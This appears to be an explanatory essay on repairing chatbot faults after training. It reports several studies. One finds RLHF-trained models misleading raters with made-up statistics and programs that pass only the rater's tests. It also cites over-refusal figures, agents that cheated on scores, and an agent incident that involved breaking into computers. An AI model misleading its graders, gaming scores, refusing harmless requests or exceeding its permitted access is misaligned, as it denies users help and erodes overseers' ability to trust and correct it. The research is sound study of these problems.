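These figures assume that raters recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they recognise it 70% of the time, the 30,000 becomes about 43,000. To have an 80% chance of showing that training halved a fault's rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, the developer would need nearly half a million random conversations from before the training and as many from after it.

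Nobody pays for that much reading, so developers look where they expect trouble. Suppose conversations about secret surveillance make up 1% of the total but contain 80% of the cases in which the chatbot encourages a delusion. The fault then occurs in 1 of every 125 of these conversations, so 5,000 of them would contain about 40 examples, which is enough to train on. The other 20% of cases are spread across all other conversations, at a rate of about 1 in 50,000. A sample of 5,000 of those would have only a 10% chance of containing one.

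Targeted sampling therefore finds faults where somebody thought to look. Software can widen the search. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced "abstractive red-teaming", which searches for categories of user queries, described in ordinary language, that reliably make a model act out of character. It could find a category that no rater would have suggested. But somebody still has to define what counts as acting out of character, and the search will miss faults that the definition leaves out.

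### Training may hide a behaviour without removing its source

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the inside of GPT-2 medium, a small early model from OpenAI, before and after training it to avoid toxic text. They trained a simple classifier on about 560,000 online comments to find a direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to toxicity, then searched the network for components whose output points in that direction. Some promoted swear words and others insults such as "idiots". Subtracting one component's output as the model wrote lowered its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which suggests that such components help produce the toxic text.

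Lee and colleagues then trained the model by DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Its toxicity score fell to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts that usually provoke very toxic text. Yet its weights hardly changed, and the toxic components stayed practically the same. Many tiny changes throughout the network together shifted the model's internal state so that it activated those components less. Lee and colleagues say the training bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

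This may explain why refusals erode. If only a small shift suppresses the old behaviour, another small shift can bring it back. The evidence is narrow, though, because the researchers studied one behaviour in GPT-2 medium, which is not a chatbot, and used software-generated training pairs.

Refusals in larger models seem to have a related weakness. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbots with their base models and found that safety training had mainly changed the first few words of a reply. On 330 harmful requests, the chatbot version of Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. Its base model gave harmful replies to 69% of the requests. When the researchers started the base model's replies with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A model can thus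 become much safer on a standard test by learning little more than to open its replies with a refusal.

Grading does not correct this. Once the model opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it hardly ever writes one that starts badly, so almost no grades cover what it should do partway through a bad reply. Supervised fine-tuning leaves the same gap, because nobody asked to write an example reply would start explaining how to commit a burglary and then refuse. Both teams showed that people can undo this kind of training.

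Qi and colleagues wrote the missing examples, in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns back to a refusal. Training on these often made the model more robust. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, changed the order of the training instead. They first had each model answer every prompt and measured whether its answer was closer to the safe reply in the pair or to the unsafe one. They then trained the model in three stages, starting with pairs where its answer was already closer to the safe reply and ending with the hardest. After each stage, the new model became the starting point from which DPO measures how much the model has changed, which lets the model change more in total.

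On three models with 8 to 9 billion weights, this reduced harmful replies on unfamiliar tests by 13.6 percentage points on average, and successful jailbreaks by 16.5 points. The effect on harmful text also extended beyond the first few words, and the models hardly ever refused harmless requests. These results are encouraging, but Kumar and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and tested no larger models.

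Kumar and colleagues also found a simpler reason why safety training can be weak. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a popular collection of graded pairs, an automated grader judged 82% of the preferred replies unsafe. Raters had only been asked which reply was safer, and often both were unsafe. In another collection, HH-RLHF, 87% of the rejected replies were safe, because raters had rejected them for being unhelpful. A developer who used either set without filtering it would often train the model towards harm. Kumar and colleagues removed such pairs before running their experiments.

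Other researchers question how shallow the safety training is. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful reply gets longer, the model's internal state indicates the harm more clearly. The signal is hard to read from the words the model is writing, but becomes clear when the researchers insert the marker that normally opens the chatbot's turn. If this holds generally, the model still represents the harm late in a reply, but this doesn't stop the reply. A developer could use the signal in an output filter.

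### Raters reward what convinces them

A rater can only reward a correct answer if she can tell that it is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when she often can't. One model with 7 billion weights answered two-choice questions about long stories and gave arguments for its answers. Another of the same size wrote short programs. The researchers trained both by reinforcement learning, using reward models based on human judgements for the story questions. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

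They then had people judge the output on 250 questions per task, without telling them which version of the model had written it. The 35 raters who judged the stories were experienced readers and had three minutes per answer. The 10 who judged the programs were students who knew the programming language well and had ten minutes. All earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
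|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model made for the task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model from general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the models were trained, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. In the first row, the raters did worse than chance. The trained models' answers contained made-up statistics and quotations that sounded authoritative, and their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Their programs were also harder to read. One passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set, although it failed the rater's first test.

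The story results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that training had cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens, though the average story has about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from what was left. The reward model didn't see the story at all, so the model being trained could learn to sound right but not to answer correctly.

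Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the second row with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original set-up. They did not repeat the study with human raters or the training for the other two rows. The programming task had a similar but smaller flaw, as about a third of its problems were also missing part of their text. The programming result is the more credible of the two, but it concerns a reward that nobody would choose for a real repair.

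Wen's team told their critics that they had limited the reward model's information intentionally, since human judges in earlier studies hadn't seen the whole text either. This defence has some merit, because a rater with three minutes can't properly check a 5,000-token story that takes roughly a quarter of an hour to read. The critics accept that training on human feedback gives a model some incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this incentive has much effect when the model has enough information to answer well. For a developer repairing a chatbot, the experiment is best read as a warning about tasks whose graders can't check the answers. The contract raters who had to grade replies outside their own field were in a similar position.

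*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) proposes giving raters an AI assistant to help them check facts. It also proposes "hybridization", which means using human judgements for some items and AI judgements for others. It warns that people find it hard to add anything when the AI is already the better judge.

The largest test so far supports the warning. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Raters judged, for example, whether a model was being deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. The majority answer of three unassisted raters was right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, but they made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would be right 78% of the time.

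Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet listed its three best answers in random order with a reason for each. In the other, Google's Gemini split the task into parts and asked the rater to fill in those it was unsure of:

| | Rater majority right overall | Right when the assistant's model was wrong, without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.5% | – |
| Three answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% |
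| Task split up by Gemini | 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy was nearly the same with and without help, but raters with help corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors, about 71 per 1,000 items compared with about 127 without it. When Sonnet ranked a wrong answer first and listed the right one below it, raters picked the right one only 11% of the time in one set of tasks and 16% in another. Gemini was supposed to leave the hard parts to people, but on one set it had already filled in 96% of the parts, so the raters were mostly reviewing its work.

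The study compares conditions but doesn't prove that the help caused the difference. Better assistants might also do better, since both methods improved judgements about bias by more than 30 points. But a developer who gives raters an assistant should check how often they overrule it when it is wrong. If they rarely do, the grades will mostly reproduce the assistant's opinions while still requiring human labour. Choosing automatically between the human and AI answers didn't solve the problem either, and was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using the better of the two.

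### Corrections overshoot

After an incident, the developer collects many examples of the fault and trains the model to avoid it. If the training data contains few harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, the model can score well by refusing anything that looks similar. If someone then asks how to kill a process on a computer, the model may lecture them about violence. Raters who see only the harmful requests never see such replies, so they can't mark them down.

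Google described both kinds of overshoot in February 2024, after Gemini had produced pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers with varied ethnic backgrounds. It said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where that was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused some innocuous requests. Tuning can involve methods other than rating, so the case doesn't show that raters' grades were responsible.

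Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless requests that look suspicious. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, ran five such tests and five of safety on open models. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights. The last column leaves out OR-Bench-Hard, the most difficult of the over-refusal tests:

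| Version of the model | Safe replies to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused, all five tests | Harmless requests refused, without OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.9% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| One-sentence safety reminder in the system prompt | 84.2% | 12.7% | 5.7% |
| Fine-tuned on examples that reason through safety rules (STAR-1) | 91.2% | 18.9% | 10.0% |
| Wang's method | 99.0% | 4.3% | 4.1% |

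Fine-tuning on reasoning about safety rules raised safe replies by 22 percentage points, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 14. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many of the suspicious-looking requests are harmful. If 50 in 1,000 are, the chatbot gives about 11 fewer harmful replies and refuses about 130 more harmless requests. A developer under public pressure may accept this, because harmful replies get much more press coverage than needless refusals.

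Wang and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by keeping the rules out of the training examples. When their model flags a request as possibly risky, it can look up a document of 107 safety rules before it answers. During reinforcement learning, a safe reply to a harmful request earned 1.5 points. A safe reply to a harmless request earned only 0.5, plus another 1.0 if the model answered the request, so refusing everything no longer earned the most points. The model still came to consult the rules too often, so the researchers gave more weight in training to whichever kind of reply was rarer, with or without a lookup.

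The bottom row of the table probably overstates the gain. The harmless training requests came from the same collection as OR-Bench-Hard, the test that accounts for all of the improvement over the original model. On the other four tests, the new model refused slightly more often than the original. The researchers also used the same family of automated grader to reward the model and to test it. Even so, the new model's refusal rate of 4.1% is well below the 10% of the model fine-tuned on safety rules, and the new model was also safer. Rewarding helpful answers to suspicious-looking requests seems to be a sound part of any repair.

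### A good reply can end a bad series of actions

An agent may take hundreds of actions before it reports back, and a rater who grades only the report can approve work that involved breaking into someone else's computer. Grading each action separately doesn't solve this, since most steps of a break-in look like ordinary computer work. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It could not find a single root cause. The company has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, which shows whether the agent gives up or breaks the rules. Such a test is useful against a known fault, but Anthropic says that finding the most worrying behaviours before release remains difficult. Raters can also miss dangers when they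 read the whole plan. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unassisted raters recognised 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans, while raters with AI help recognised 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the kind of help.

### Repairs that held on new cases

Training a model after a fault appears can also work well, at least for faults that people know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents repair ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, social bias and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the models they repaired had about 2 to 7 billion weights.

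Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received its scores on three to five tests. It could then improve the method or borrow from the other agents. It never saw the test questions and was not allowed to copy replies from a stronger model. A second AI system checked the code before each run.

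The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. A model that rises from 40% to 70% on a test, for example, has closed half of the gap. They combined the results of the three tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no progress, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on two tests and neglecting the third. They also rejected methods that clearly worsened the model's general knowledge, school mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

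The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, according to Anthropic's summary. The researchers then checked the repairs on new cases:

- For all ten faults, the top method beat the unrepaired model on a further test that the agents had not known about.
- In simulated conversations of one, three and five turns, the repaired models behaved better for almost every fault and length.
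- The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

When agents trained against only one test, their improvement did not carry over to other tests. A developer who repairs a chatbot against a single set of complaints should likewise expect the repair not to carry over to other faults.

The agents also did better than 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing a score, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

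Sycophancy, the fault behind OpenAI's withdrawn update, was among the harder faults to correct. In two runs that served as a baseline for other experiments, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another automated agent that reduced sycophancy as well as political bias, which the larger study did not cover.

Hardly any of this involved raters. The agents built most of their training data from the model's own replies and simple rules, and automated tests showed what had worked. People contributed mainly by choosing and checking the tests. The study therefore shows that post-training can correct a well-defined fault, but not that human ratings are the best way to do it. It also doesn't solve the problem of rare faults, since an agent can't improve its score on a test that nobody has devised. *Automated alignment is harder than you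 think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that in research that is harder to check, automated work might look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

Chen and colleagues tried one repair on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. They gave the task to Claude Sonnet 5, which tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on a combined test of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. For this model, the researchers also rejected any method that made it refuse more harmless requests. They did not test whether the repairs would survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that a commercial model would normally go through.
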